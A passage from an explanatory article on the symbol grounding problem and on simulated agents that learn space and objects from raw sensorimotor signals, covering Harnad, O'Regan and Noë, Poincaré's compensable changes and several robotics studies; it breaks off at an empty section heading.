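# Can agents that learn only from sensorimotor invariants ground concepts of objects and space?

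## The symbol grounding problem and agents that start with uninterpreted signals

The symbol grounding problem is the question of how the symbols in a system can have meaning for the system itself, and not only for the people who interpret it. When a calculator displays "7", its owner takes it to stand for a number, but nothing in the calculator's workings depends on that reading. The psychologist Stevan Harnad gave the problem its standard form in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). The problem began as an objection to the theory that the mind is a symbol-manipulating program and has since become an objection to language models.

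A small body of work in robotics studies agents, many of them simulated, that exchange streams of numbers with their sensors and motors. The agents aren't told which numbers come from a camera and which from a joint. They learn what stays the same when they move or when the world changes, and with some help from their designers, they can use this to build structures that resemble space and objects. Whether those structures are concepts that have meaning for the agent is a separate and harder question.

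### Harnad's dictionary

Harnad defined a symbol system as a set of arbitrary physical tokens, such as marks on paper or states of a computer, that explicit rules combine and recombine purely by their shape. The rules are themselves strings of tokens, and the whole system must be systematically interpretable. A thermostat doesn't meet this definition because, although we can describe it as following the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", it doesn't contain that rule as a string of separable parts. A computer program does meet it. If all the program's tokens are consistently swapped for others, it runs exactly as before, so the tokens' shapes cannot be what gives them meaning.

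Where does the meaning come from, then? Harnad's example is a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each unknown string leads to a definition made up of other unknown strings, and each of those leads to more. For someone who already speaks another language the task is difficult but perhaps not hopeless, since cryptologists have managed something like it with ancient scripts. They could draw on a first language, on experience of the world and on guesses about what an ancient people would have written about. For someone with no first language Harnad thinks the task impossible, and that, he argues, is the position of a purely symbolic machine. A bigger book would not help: in a footnote he adds that the learner would be just as stuck with the whole of Chinese literature. (He took his cue from John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about a man who answers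 Chinese questions by rule and understands none of them.)

*The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues, 2014) measured how many words a reader must already know to learn the rest of a dictionary from its definitions. It treated dictionaries as graphs, with an arrow from each defining word to each word it helps define. Circular definitions form loops in the graph, and nobody can learn a loop of unknown words by looking them up. A set of known words is therefore enough to define all the others if and only if it includes at least one word from every loop. The smallest such sets contained about 1% of the dictionary's words, and every dictionary has a huge number of such sets. The 1% figure is rough, because the analysis ignored syntax and used only the first sense of each word. But some words must always be learned another way, because any finite dictionary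 that defines every word using other words must contain a loop.

The obvious reply to the symbol grounding problem is to connect the system to a sensor, such as a camera. Defenders of the symbolic theory, such as the philosopher Jerry Fodor, held that symbols get their meaning when the system connects to the world "in the right way". Harnad answered that finding the right way is nearly the whole problem of cognition. Someone still has to explain how the system distinguishes horses from everything it could mistake for a horse.

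### The three-level remedy

Harnad's own proposal starts with iconic representations, which are analogue copies of the pattern a thing casts on the sense organs, such as the shape of a horse on the retina. A system can judge how alike two inputs are by laying one icon over another, but it cannot identify either one this way, because the icons of horses shade continuously into those of mules and donkeys. To identify an input, it needs categorical representations, which are icons filtered down to the invariant features that reliably separate members of a category from things they could be confused with. Evolution may have supplied some of the detectors for these features, but Harnad thought that experience must supply most of them. He suggested learning them with neural networks trained on icons paired with feedback about the correct name.

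Symbols come last. The elementary ones are arbitrary names attached to categories, and they combine into descriptions such as "zebra = horse & stripes". Someone who can recognise horses and stripes but has never seen a zebra could use this description to identify one at first sight. "Zebra" gets its grounding from "horse" and "stripes", and on this view the rest of the vocabulary can be grounded the same way.

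Harnad argued that an icon of a horse no more means "horse" than a camera image does. Even a reliable horse detector with a name attached gives only what he called "an inert taxonomy" until such names can be combined by rule into propositions. An agent that has learned to tell objects apart has therefore reached at most the middle level of his scheme.

The scheme also depends on a teacher. In *Connecting Object to Symbol in Modeling Cognition*, Harnad (1992) describes category learning as supervised, meaning that there is a right and a wrong way to sort and the learner somehow senses the consequences of sorting badly. He hardly discusses movement in the 1990 paper, where he sets motor skills aside in a footnote on the assumption that his sensory account will also apply to them. By contrast, the agents in the robotics work receive no names or corrections, and they find their invariants by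 moving.

### Words, symbols, categories and concepts

A symbol is any token in a rule-governed system of the kind just described, such as a word or a variable in a computer program. Words are symbols that belong to a public language. Harnad (2024), in *Language Writ Large*, holds that content words such as "cat" have referents, mostly categories rather than individuals, and that only whole propositions have meanings. Words like "if" have uses but no referents, so the grounding problem does not arise for them.

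A system has a sensory category if it responds alike to some inputs and differently to others. It needs no name for the category; a coin-sorting machine, for example, has several. A concept requires more, though philosophers dispute how much. A common minimum is that its owner can apply it incorrectly as well as correctly, use it when the thing is absent, and combine it with other concepts, so that someone who can think that the cat is on the mat can also think that the mat is on the cat. A coin sorter does not meet this minimum, however reliable it is, but a robot without language might in principle do so, because none of these abilities obviously requires language.

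The current argument over language models concerns systems that learn words first and sensory categories, if any, second. Harnad maintains that the models' words are parasitic on the experience of the people who wrote the training text, as a dictionary's words are on that of its lexicographers. According to *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), he thinks adding images produces only a Chinese–image dictionary, in which the images are one more statistical code. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) largely agrees with him, concluding that the models circumvent the grounding problem because they work on content that people have already grounded. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues instead that patterns of co-occurrence among words may be all that grounding requires, provided the patterns have the right causes. Agents that start from raw signals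 are a cleaner case in one respect, because they contain no human text from which to borrow meaning.

### The naive agent

In *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness* (2001), the psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë illustrate what starting from raw signals involves. They imagine engineers steering an underwater vessel around the wreck of the Titanic when a sea monster scrambles the control cable. The screens and dials no longer make sense, and the levers have lost their usual functions. By pressing buttons and watching how the panel changes, the engineers can work out which controls move the vessel and which lights carry signals from outside it. O'Regan and Noë suggest that the brain has a similar task, since nothing about a nerve signal in itself marks it as coming from the eye or the hand.

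The engineers have an advantage, however. They already know that there is an ocean out there, and what a camera does. They resemble the person who learns Chinese as a second language. A naive agent is in the position of the first-language learner: it has no prior knowledge of its body, its sensors or the outside world, or even that there is such a thing as space. Laflaquière, O'Regan and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering space*, describe its whole experience with two lists of numbers. The motor state m is the list it sends to its motors, and the sensory state s is the list that arrives from its sensors. Everything else about the scene, such as where the objects are and what colour they have, goes into a third quantity, the environmental state e. One formula connects them:

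s = φ_e(m)

In environment e, motor state m produces sensory state s. The function φ encodes the physics of the world and the build of the agent's body, including the optics of any eye. The agent is given neither φ nor e, and can only try values of m and record the resulting values of s. The formula assumes for simplicity that motors reach their positions at once and sensors respond without delay, so the agent has no dynamics to deal with. It also omits proprioception (signals that report the configuration of the agent's own body), which is assumed to duplicate m.

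### Contingencies and invariants

A sensorimotor contingency is a lawful relation between what an agent does and how its sensory input changes. O'Regan and Noë illustrate it with an example from the neuroscientist Donald MacKay, a hand holding a bottle. While the hand keeps still, the skin soon provides very little information, yet the person goes on feeling a bottle. The person remains ready for the sensations that movement would bring. Sliding the fingers slightly would give the feel of smooth glass. Moving the hand up would bring it to the narrower neck, and moving it down would bring the fingers to the rougher paper label. For O'Regan and Noë, perceiving the bottle consists in exercising practical mastery of relations like these. They build a theory of visual consciousness on this idea, but the robotics work does not need that theory.

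Buhrmann, Di Paolo and Barandiaran (2013), in *A Dynamical Systems Account of Sensorimotor Contingencies*, found that researchers had never defined the term precisely, and distinguished four meanings. The formula above matches the meaning they call the sensorimotor environment: everything that a given body could sense in a given setting for each possible motor command, whatever the agent does. The other three meanings also depend on the agent's own behaviour. For example, a person with a single light detector on one hand can judge how far away a lamp is, but only by sweeping the arm along an arc that keeps the detector on the lamp, and the regularity they rely on exists only during that sweep.

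An invariant is a feature of the relations between movement and sensory input that stays the same across different scenes, starting positions or bodily configurations. A toy agent from Laflaquière, O'Regan and colleagues' *Learning agent's spatial configuration from sensorimotor invariants* (2018) shows why an agent has to look for invariants in these relations and not in the sensory input alone. One motor slides two light sensors along a line, among five point lights. Each sensor's reading is the sum, over the five lights, of one divided by the squared distance to the light. As the agent moves, its pair of readings traces a curve. If the lights are rearranged, the same movements trace a completely different curve. The sensory input depends mostly on the lights, and nothing stable in it corresponds to the line along which the agent moves.

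If the agent has a second motor that pushes the sensors along the same line, different motor settings can put the sensors in the same place. For example, if the sensors' position is the sum of the two settings, then (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1) all put them in one place and yield the same readings. The agent can detect this match without any notion of place. When the lights move, the readings change, but they are still the same for all three settings. This grouping of motor settings is an invariant, and an outside observer can see that each group corresponds to one position on the line. A grouping must hold in every environment to count as an invariant. In a single scene, two different positions might give the same readings because the lights are arranged symmetrically, and only a change of scene would show that the match was accidental.

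Invariants of this sort suit an agent that cannot interpret its signals, because they do not depend on how the signals are coded. O'Regan and Noë give the example of a straight line long enough to fill the view. If the eye moves along the line, the same receptors stay stimulated, so the signal to the brain does not change. This would still be true if the optic nerve were scrambled at random or the retina were corrugated. Harnad's invariant features are properties of the sensory pattern itself, such as what images of horses have in common, whereas the invariant in this example is a property of how movement affects the pattern.

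### Built-in and learned world models

A naive agent starts without a world model but may well develop one. A world model, in the broad sense, is anything internal that predicts how the world or the sensory input will change. In conventional robotics, the designer supplies much of this model. For example, the designer may give the robot a set of rigid parts and joints, and the robot has to find the combination that best fits its data. Or the robot may map a building as it drives around, but the designer has already built in the assumptions that there is a space to map and that the robot's actions are movements within it.

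Laflaquière and Hemion (2016), in *Grounding object perception in a naive agent's sensorimotor experience*, leave all of that out and give the agent a drive to predict its own sensorimotor experience. They expect the agent to develop an internal model of the environment as a result. They concede that such agents "can't be complete tabula rasa", since an agent without some drive to act and to process data would do nothing. O'Regan and Noë might object to the word "model", because on their theory the outside world serves as its own representation. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because a world model in the sense used here can be a table recording which sensory state follows which movement, which does not resemble an inner picture.

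### Three questions in one

The question of whether such agents can ground concepts of objects and space has three parts. The first is whether an agent can learn the structure of space, or of an object, from s and m alone. Mathematics and experiment can settle this, since the experimenter knows the true geometry of the simulated world and can compare it with what the agent has learned.

Every experiment gives the agent something to start with, even if only an urge to explore and a world that stays still for long enough. The more of the answer is supplied beforehand, the less the agent's success shows. The philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi therefore propose a strict requirement, the zero semantical commitment condition, which forbids putting any meanings into the agent, either at the start or later.

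An agent could learn the geometry of space perfectly and still have only what Harnad called an inert taxonomy, not a grounded concept. His 1990 behavioural test was whether a system can discriminate, identify and describe everything its symbols refer to. An agent without words cannot describe anything, so it fails this test whatever it has learned about space. A fairer standard would require an account of what the agent's internal states are about and what would make one of them mistaken.

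## Space defined by the changes an agent can cancel

In his 1895 essay "L'espace et la géométrie", the French mathematician Henri Poincaré asked how a mind with access only to nerve signals could arrive at geometry. He answered that it must look for changes it can undo by moving. Much of the robotics work on how naive agents find space derives from this argument.

### Poincaré's argument

Poincaré began by distinguishing geometrical space from raw sensory signals. Laflaquière, Argentieri and colleagues (2018), in *A Non-linear Approach to Space Dimension Perception by a Naive Agent*, summarise his point that the set of possible sensory states lacks the familiar properties of space. An eye with a thousand light-sensitive cells delivers a thousand numbers, so its states can vary along a thousand dimensions, not three. Geometrical space is also the same at every point and in every direction,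 while the set of sensory states is not. To find space, an agent has to look at how its sensory states change.

Some changes occur while the agent is sending motor commands and others while it keeps still. A naive agent can tell these apart because it has a record of its own commands. Poincaré called a change external if it happens without any command, and then asked which external changes a movement could reverse. Terekhov and O'Regan give the example of a red ball that moves a metre away in *Space as an Invention of Active Agents* (2016). The image on the retina changes, but someone who walks a metre in the same direction gets the original image back. If the ball turned green instead, walking would not restore the original image.

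When the world changes an agent's sensory input, the change is compensable if the agent can cancel it by moving, and a state change if no movement can cancel it. Poincaré proposed that the compensable changes are the displacements, and that the notion of space comes from them. To apply his test, an agent checks whether its sensory state, a list of numbers, is the same after its own movement as it was before the change.

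The last step concerns how displacements combine. One displacement followed by another makes a third, and every displacement has an opposite that reverses it, so displacements form what mathematicians call a group. The dimension of the group is the number of independent ways of moving. It is one for a line, three for a plane (two directions to slide and one way to turn), and six for ordinary space (three directions to slide and three axes to turn about). An agent that finds six independent compensable changes therefore has some evidence that its world is three-dimensional, although it has never measured a length.

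Laflaquière and colleagues restate the argument in terms of redundancy. An object's move to the left and the agent's move to the right can have the same effect on the sensors, so the agent can cancel the object's move by going left too. They think this explains why we experience ourselves as sharing one space with the things around us, since either we or they can produce the same sensory change. It would also explain why space seems independent of its contents, because the movement that compensates for a chair's displacement would also compensate for a table's.

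The test can misclassify changes if the agent's senses are too limited. Suppose an agent has a single light sensor and faces a single lamp. The sensor's reading falls to a quarter if the lamp moves to twice the distance, or if it stays put and dims to a quarter of its brightness. The agent can restore the reading in both cases by halving its distance to the lamp, so it has to class dimming as a displacement. An agent with a many-celled eye can tell the difference, because approaching a dimmed lamp makes the lamp's image larger than it was before the dimming.

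The philosopher Jean Nicod took the idea further in *The Foundations of Geometry and Induction* (1929). Terekhov and O'Regan credit him with showing that the order of sensations in time can determine the topology of space (roughly, which places border on which). They also borrow his word "sensible" for spatial notions that an agent defines entirely within its own experience. This research lapsed after Nicod until roboticists revived it.

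### Counting the compensable dimensions

Philipona, O'Regan and Nadal (2003), in *Is There Something Out There?*, turned Poincaré's argument into a procedure that a simulated organism can carry out, whatever the wiring between its brain and its sensors and motors. The organism starts from some reference situation and collects small sensory changes under three conditions. First only its body moves, then only the environment changes, and then both change together. Each time it counts the independent directions in which its sensory state varied. The number of compensable dimensions is then

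compensable = body only + environment only − both together

The formula works because the sum of the first two counts includes every shared direction twice, once for the body and once for the environment, while the count for both together includes it only once. Subtracting that count from the sum leaves the number of shared directions. These are the changes that either the body or the environment can produce, so each can cancel the other's.

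In a simple example, an eye can slide left or right in front of a scene that can slide or dim. Moving the eye produces one independent kind of sensory change, and changing the scene produces two. When both vary at once there are still two, because sliding the eye produces no change that sliding the scene could not. The formula therefore gives 1 + 2 − 2 = 1 compensable kind of change. The agent can compensate for sliding but not for dimming, and it finds this out without knowing which of its signals relate to position.

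The Neurorobotics Project's *Source code for sensorimotor_dependencies.organisms*, a later reimplementation of the 2003 paper, describes the simplest of its organisms in detail. Randomly chosen non-linear functions convert the organism's 40 output numbers into the positions of an arm's four joints and of two eyes. Each eye has 20 light sensors, and the environment consists of three lights. The organism first has to discard its proprioception, which it can identify as the inputs that stay constant when the environment changes and its commands do not. Each eye has three coordinates for position and three for orientation, so the body should contribute 12 dimensions. The three lights, with three coordinates each, should contribute nine. Moving the eyes and lights together as one rigid block does not change the sensory input, and there are six independent ways to do that, so body and environment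 together should give 15 dimensions. The difference, 12 + 9 − 15 = 6, matches the number of independent rigid motions in three-dimensional space.

Getting these counts from data is harder. The sample run in the reimplementation's documentation found 10 + 5 − 11 = 4, even though its random changes to the commands were on the order of a hundred-millionth of a unit. In a follow-up paper, *Perception of the structure of the physical world using unknown multimodal sensors*, Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues conceded that their earlier method had needed "an unrealistic level of accuracy" and replaced it with a more stable one.

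They tested the new method on a virtual rat's head with eyes, ears and whiskers. Sixteen parameters controlled it: six for the position and orientation of the head and, for each eye, three for its orientation, one for the pupil and one for the eyelids. The algorithm had no access to these parameters. It output 300 numbers, which a random matrix converted into the sixteen parameters. The head's 80 light-sensitive cells, two ears and eight whiskers produced 90 signals, which a second random matrix converted into the 300 numbers the algorithm received.

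The algorithm found 14 dimensions for the body, which is correct because each eye's pupil and eyelids only change how much light gets in, and so count as one parameter. It found 27 dimensions for the environment, which was nine light sources free to move in three dimensions, and 35 for the body and environment together. That gives 14 + 27 − 35 = 6 dimensions of compensating movement. The algorithm also recovered motor commands that produce these movements. Random commands had made the head, eyes and lids twitch independently, but the recovered commands moved the head rigidly, each in an arbitrary mixture of sliding and turning.

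The rat can compensate for changes along six of the 27 environmental dimensions. The other 21 are changes in the lights' positions relative to one another, such as one light moving while the other eight stay still. The rat can follow the light that moved, but then its input from the other eight changes, so no movement restores the whole sensory state. An agent that applies Poincaré's test to its whole input can therefore recognise the displacement of an entire scene, but cannot distinguish the movement of one thing among several from a change of shape. To notice that a single thing has moved, it first needs some way of dividing up its sensory input.

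In Laflaquière and colleagues' simulation, a human-like head could turn but not travel, its two eyes could turn independently, and three lights moved over a sphere around it. The correct count is 9 + 6 − 12 = 3, for the three rotations of the head. A linear method of estimating the dimensions worked well when no movement exceeded a millionth of a degree, but got steadily worse as the movements grew, because larger movements trace out curved surfaces in the space of sensory states. A standard non-linear technique did no better, never finding the nine or the twelve and finding the six in only about 40% of trials. The researchers attributed this to the data being stretched along a few directions, and proposed that the agent adjust its exploration to even out the data. The formula is sound, but a robot that makes movements of an ordinary size can't easily get the three numbers it needs.

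Three is also the count for a plane, so the agent cannot tell from the number alone which kind of world it is in. It can tell from whether the order of movements matters. Sliding north and then east on a plane has the same result as doing the reverse, while small turns of a head about two different axes always give different results in different orders. Philipona and colleagues were already experimenting with a way to measure such effects, which would let their algorithm distinguish sliding from turning.

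### Pairing body signals before and after a change

The dimension count gives the number of independent displacements near one reference situation, but it doesn't let the agent recognise that two displacements are the same when they start from different places or involve different things. Terekhov and O'Regan supply a way to do this. Their simplest agent has a tray-like body in which a muscle moves a single light sensor along a line. A proprioceptive signal varies with the sensor's position, but the agent doesn't know how. The agent scans the scene by moving the sensor from end to end, and records the light reading that goes with each proprioceptive signal. Then the scene shifts, and the agent scans again. Wherever a reading from the first scan matches one from the second, the agent pairs the two proprioceptive signals.

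Suppose the sensor can occupy positions 0 to 5 and the muscle signal is the square of the position. The brightness at the six positions is 3, 7, 1, 8, 2 and 6. Now the scene shifts by one position, so that a brightness of 5 comes into view at position 0 and the 6 at position 5 moves out of view.

| Sensor position (hidden from the agent) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muscle signal | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
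| Brightness before the shift | 3 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Brightness after the shift | 5 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 2 |

Before the shift the agent got a reading of 3 at muscle signal 0, and now it gets 3 at muscle signal 1. It got 7 at signal 1, and now gets it at signal 4. Matching the remaining readings in the same way gives the full set of pairs:

0→1, 1→4, 4→9, 9→16, 16→25

Terekhov and O'Regan call this list a sensible rigid displacement. In Poincaré's terms, it is a table of compensating movements. For each muscle signal before the change, it gives the signal that restores the same reading afterwards.

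A different scene with brightness 4, 9, 2, 5, 7 and 1 would give different readings throughout, but the same five pairs. The reason is clear from the formula behind them. If p is the muscle signal before the shift, the position is √p. The matching position after the shift is √p + 1, so the new muscle signal is

p′ = (√p + 1)²

Brightness does not appear in the formula, so the pairs depend only on the size of the shift and on how the muscle signal encodes position. They would be the same if the scene stayed still and the agent's body moved one position in the opposite direction, since only the relative displacement matters. The muscle signal rises by 1 in the first pair and by 9 in the last, and the signals alone give no indication that these steps are equal. The agent can group them because the same displacement produces both.

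Composing the function with itself means following two arrows in a row. The agent gets 0→4 from 0→1 and 1→4, and the rest of the list gives 1→9, 4→16 and 9→25. These are the pairs that a shift of two positions would produce, so the agent can work out a double displacement from a single one. However, the functions do not quite form a group, because the agent's view has edges and compositions lose whatever falls outside them. Composing a shift with its reverse should give the function that pairs every signal with itself, but in the example it gives only five of those six pairs, because signal 25 has no partner after the first shift.

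False matches can also occur. If the third brightness value were 3 instead of 1, the scene would contain two 3s, and the agent would pair 0 with 9 as well as with 1. A change of scene exposes false matches, as it did for the toy agent with two motors. They are much rarer when an agent has many sensors that must all match at once.

### The two-dimensional simulation

Terekhov and O'Regan tested the idea on a tray-shaped agent that moves on a plane. Its retina has nine photoreceptors and can slide in two directions within the tray. Eight proprioceptors register the retina's position, and Terekhov and O'Regan spaced them unevenly so that the agent's signals would give a distorted picture of position. During learning, the agent faced 200 randomly scattered lights. It scanned them, hopped to a new location near enough for the two scans to overlap, and scanned again. It counted two sensory states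 as matching only if all nine photoreceptors agreed to within a small tolerance. The hops covered a 91-by-91 grid of destinations and yielded 8,281 functions.

The first test was whether the agent could recognise a displacement regardless of what moved. It saw a circle of lights move, then saw a circle, a square, a triangle or a star make a similar move from a different starting point. It computed the function for each move and compared the two. Over 1,000 trials, it tended to identify the moves as the same when they were the same or nearly so, even though its photoreceptor readings had changed in quite different ways.

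In the second test, the agent hopped while a circle of lights either kept its shape or changed its length along one axis by up to 50%. The agent had to judge whether the scene itself had changed. It looked for a function that would account for the whole difference between its two scans, and concluded that the scene had changed if no function fitted well enough. Comparing the raw readings would not have worked, because in the researchers' example a stretched circle seen after a hop gave readings closer to the original than an undistorted one did. The agent judged accurately whatever the length of the hop. Terekhov and O'Regan describe this ability as the basis for a notion of space as an unchanging medium through which the agent moves.

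The third test concerned relative position. The agent made one direct hop to a destination and recorded the function. It then went back and took a route of two, three or four hops. Each route had a new set of lights so that the agent could not recognise the view on arrival. The agent composed the functions for the separate hops and could usually tell from the result whether the route had ended close to the original destination. Its accuracy fell with more hops because small errors added up.

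These results show that the functions contain the information a spatial task requires. They are weaker evidence that an agent would arrive at the functions unaided. Terekhov and O'Regan set the tolerances for "same displacement" and "unchanged scene" using their own knowledge of the true distances and distortions. During learning they also showed the agent only rigid displacements, so it never had to distinguish these from other kinds of change. They argue that it could have. In pilot runs they let the scene shift and then deform along one axis. The resulting functions contained less than 3% of the points that a rigid displacement gives, and those points varied greatly from scene to scene. An agent that kept only functions with many points would therefore end up with nearly the same set as one shown only rigid displacements. The agent also needs a reliable one-to-one link between its muscle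 signals and its sensor positions. Legs do not provide one, since repeating the same leg movement ten times carries the body ten times as far, and Terekhov and O'Regan say their algorithm would need improving to handle that case.

### Missing and extra dimensions

If space is whatever an agent can compensate for, agents with different bodies will find different spaces. The tray agent's retina can slide but cannot turn. When a scene rotates, the agent cannot restore its earlier readings by moving, so rotation looks to it like a deformation. Terekhov and O'Regan accept that this agent will treat relative position as a spatial property but group orientation with shape and colour.

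They also imagine an agent that can stretch its retina as well as move it. If its whole body could stretch too, or if the things around it often did, the agent could cancel some changes of size and would class stretching as a displacement. Size would then be for that agent much what position is for us. A stretchable retina alone would not be enough, because something in the world or in the rest of the body has to undergo the changes that the retina cancels.

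Control over light sensitivity can add a dimension in the same way. If the sliding eye from the earlier example also has a pupil it can open and close, the body contributes two dimensions. The scene still contributes two, and varying both together still gives two, so the count becomes 2 + 2 − 2 = 2. The agent now has a second compensable dimension, and it treats a dimmer scene as one that has moved away in a peculiar direction. The Neurorobotics Project's *Documentation* gives an everyday example, in which a light becomes twice as bright and half-closing the eyes restores the original input. The project's source code includes an organism that controls its own pupils in a world of lights with varying brightness. According to the notes in the code, this organism should have one more compensable dimension than before, which would make seven. The extra dimension comes only from brightening all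 the lights together, because a pupil cannot cancel the brightening of one light among several.

This extra dimension appears only if the lighting varies. Philipona and colleagues' rat could control its pupils, but the lights around it moved without dimming, so the pupils had nothing to compensate for and the count of dimensions stayed at six. An automatic pupil reflex should not add a dimension either. If the pupil shrinks by itself to keep the total light constant, a general brightening doesn't change the agent's signals, so the agent has nothing to cancel. Laflaquière and colleagues treat a change in a sensor's sensitivity as a standard example of something non-spatial, arguing that the environment could not produce the same effect. But it could if the lighting varied. They do restrict the corresponding claim about colour to the motor abilities that animals and robots usually have, which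 amounts to admitting that what counts as spatial depends on the body.

An agent can also fail to learn a dimension of space because its surroundings are too poor. If it has seen only vertical stripes, its readings stay the same however far the stripes slide up or down, so it cannot learn that displacement. In 1970, Colin Blakemore and Grahame Cooper raised kittens among vertical stripes. According to Terekhov and O'Regan, who cite the experiment, the kittens were later blind to the displacement of horizontal objects.

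An agent in the striped world misses a change that it could cancel, so its notion of space is incomplete by its own standard. A few minutes in a more varied place would reveal that its body can make the compensating movement, and such experience would also correct false matches. No further experience would change how the tray agent classifies orientation, and it is much less clear that this classification is a mistake. Terekhov and O'Regan say that such an agent will not invent space "correctly", and they speak of a "false notion of space" when discussing another imagined agent, which lives among sounds and treats musical pitch as a place. They are comparing the agents' notions with a physicist's description of the world. But if the agent's classification is a prediction about which changes it can cancel, the tray agent has everything right. If it classed rotation with the displacements,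 it would expect a compensating movement that its body cannot make.

The two researchers also apply the argument to people. They suggest that physical space may have further dimensions that we take for non-spatial properties, as the tray agent does with orientation, because we cannot make the movements that would compensate for changes in them.

The human concept of space is broader than this comparison allows. People extend it from movements they can cancel to ones they can't, such as the rotation of a galaxy, which nobody can walk around. They can also suppose that space has dimensions no one has ever perceived. Nothing in the tray agent's functions lets it do either. The agent is better described as having a correct but narrower concept, of changes it can cancel, than as having our concept of space and getting it wrong.

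An agent that kept track of the order of changes could distinguish its extra pupil dimension from the other six. Dimming a scene and then moving it gives the same result as moving it and then dimming it, for every slide or turn, whereas the result of combining slides and turns can depend on their order. Stretching would be harder to isolate because its order matters too. Doubling a scene's size about a fixed point and then shifting it one metre leaves it in a different place from shifting it first and then doubling it. Order would not help an eye that can only slide and open its pupil, because its two compensable changes combine in the same way as two directions of sliding on a plane.

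## Learning a map of space from movement and prediction

To have a map of space, an agent must know which positions are neighbours and how far apart they are, as well as being able to cancel displacements one at a time. Some researchers have built such maps by collecting compensating movements and arranging them according to explicit rules. Others have trained a neural network to predict sensory input and then looked for a map in what it had learned.

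An experimenter can check the agent's map by comparing it with the true positions, which the agent never sees, or by testing whether it helps the agent do anything. An agent can do well on one check and badly on the other.

### An early robot with unlabelled sensors

In *Map Learning with Uninterpreted Sensors and Effectors*, Pierce and Kuipers (1997) gave a learning program control of a simulated robot but no information about what any of the signals meant. The robot drove around a 6 by 4 metre room on two treads, like a tank. The program sent it two numbers and received 29. The first 24 were distances to the nearest obstacle in different directions, except that one of these sensors was broken and always read 0.2. The next number was the battery's voltage, and the last four made up a compass.

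The program began by sending random commands and grouping sensors whose readings tended to be close at each moment and which spent similar shares of the time in each range of values. Neighbouring distance sensors usually meet both conditions because they point at nearly the same stretch of wall. The program used these similarities to work out the physical layout of the sensors. It then found a control signal for each of the robot's independent ways of moving and learned to follow paths. Finally, it reduced the room to a finite set of views and the actions that lead from one to another.

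Pierce and Kuipers wanted a model that their program could use to predict and navigate. The result was more like a network of routes than a map drawn to scale. Distances between places belonged to a higher level of their scheme, which Kuipers had engineered by hand in earlier work. In *Learning from Uninterpreted Experience in the SSH*, Kuipers, Beeson and colleagues (2001) wrote that the 1997 program had solved "a very restricted version" of the problem.

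### Points of view

In *Discovering space*, Laflaquière and colleagues got as far as distances, and they started from the motors instead of the sensors. Their first step generalises the toy agent with two motors, which found that several motor settings put its sensors in the same place. A point of view is the set of all motor states that give the same sensory input as one another in every environment:

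M_i = { all m_j such that φ_e(m_j) = φ_e(m_i) for every e }

An agent that knows its points of view has less to learn about each new scene. After trying one motor state, it can predict the input from every other state in the same set.

However, a point of view is not necessarily a place. Suppose the agent can also rearrange the light sensors on its retina. Each arrangement gives different readings and therefore a different point of view, even if the retina stays where it is. To pick out the places, Laflaquière and colleagues add a redundancy condition. Starting from one point of view, M_0, they count another, M_a, as spatially related to it if

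for every e_0 there is some e_b such that φ_e_0(M_a) = φ_e_b(M_0)

The input the agent gets by moving to M_a must be one it could also have got by staying at M_0 while the world changed. Displacements of the eye meet this condition. Rearranging the retina normally does not meet it, because no change to the surroundings would have the same effect in every scene.

The agent can't go through every possible scene, so it relies on Poincaré's test. Each time it cancels a change in the world, it adds the point of view it reached to the set.

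### The arm and its first map

Laflaquière and colleagues tried this on a simulated arm that moves in a plane. The arm has three segments, each one unit long, and four joints, the last of which turns an eye at the tip. The eye is a pinhole in front of a row of six light receptors. It looks at a rigid object made of ten point lights. The object can slide around the plane but cannot rotate.

The four joints control only three variables, the eye's two coordinates and the direction it faces. The arm can therefore change its posture while the eye stays still. If it keeps moving this way, it eventually returns to its first posture, so each point of view corresponds to a closed loop in the four-dimensional space of joint settings. The researchers calculated these loops and the compensating movements from the arm's known geometry, instead of leaving the agent to search for them.

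The object visited roughly 4,000 positions on a grid. Between moves, its lights had a 10% chance of rearranging at random, which no movement of the arm could cancel. The agent compensated for 648 of the displacements. Nearly all the others would have taken the eye outside the arm's working area. The eye faced the same direction in all 648 postures. Because the object never turned, turning the eye never compensated for anything, and the agent classed the eye's turning with the non-spatial changes.

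To make a map out of 648 loops, the agent needs a distance between any two of them. The researchers used the Hausdorff distance. For each joint setting in either loop, they found the distance to the nearest setting in the other loop, then took the largest of these distances. A standard algorithm then placed the loops as points in two or three dimensions, preserving the short distances as closely as possible.

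In three dimensions the points formed a curved surface like a tube. Neighbouring positions in the world were also neighbours on the tube, so the map had the right topology. In two dimensions the algorithm had to cut the tube open to flatten it. But the distances were wrong, because the agent had measured them in joint angles. By that measure, two turns of 0.1 radians at the base joint are equally long, even though the turn moves the eye by about 0.3 units when the arm is fully stretched and by only 0.15 units when the eye is half as far from the base.

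### One displacement, one length

To correct the distances, the agent can first look at an object from many points of view. After the object moves once, the agent finds, for each point of view, the movement that restores its earlier input. These movements all compensate for the same displacement, so they must have the same length, however much their joint angles differ. If the agent measures three of them as 2, 3 and 4, it replaces each measurement with the average, 3.

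The averaged distances may be inconsistent with each other. For example, a shift of two grid squares might not be twice as long as a shift of one. The algorithm therefore lays the points out again in two or three dimensions and measures the new distances between them. The researchers repeated the averaging and layout ten times.

After the tenth round, the two-dimensional map was a flat, regular grid and no longer needed a cut. It matched the true grid of eye positions almost perfectly, apart from an affine transformation (a shift, rotation, stretch or slant applied uniformly). The three-dimensional map still had a slight fold. The averaging rule makes opposite sides of each grid square equal but does not constrain the diagonals, so the map can bend like a sheet of paper. The good result in two dimensions therefore depended partly on the researchers' choice of the number of dimensions. They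 suggest that an agent could estimate this number from its data.

The rule works when an object slides but not when it rotates, because the distance the eye must travel to follow a rotation depends on how far the eye is from the centre of rotation. The same rotation therefore has no single length. In *Learning agent's spatial configuration from sensorimotor invariants*, Laflaquière and colleagues did include the eye's orientation. The map then had the topology of a plane combined with a circle, because a full turn returns the eye to its starting orientation, but its distances still came from the motors.

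### The reaching test

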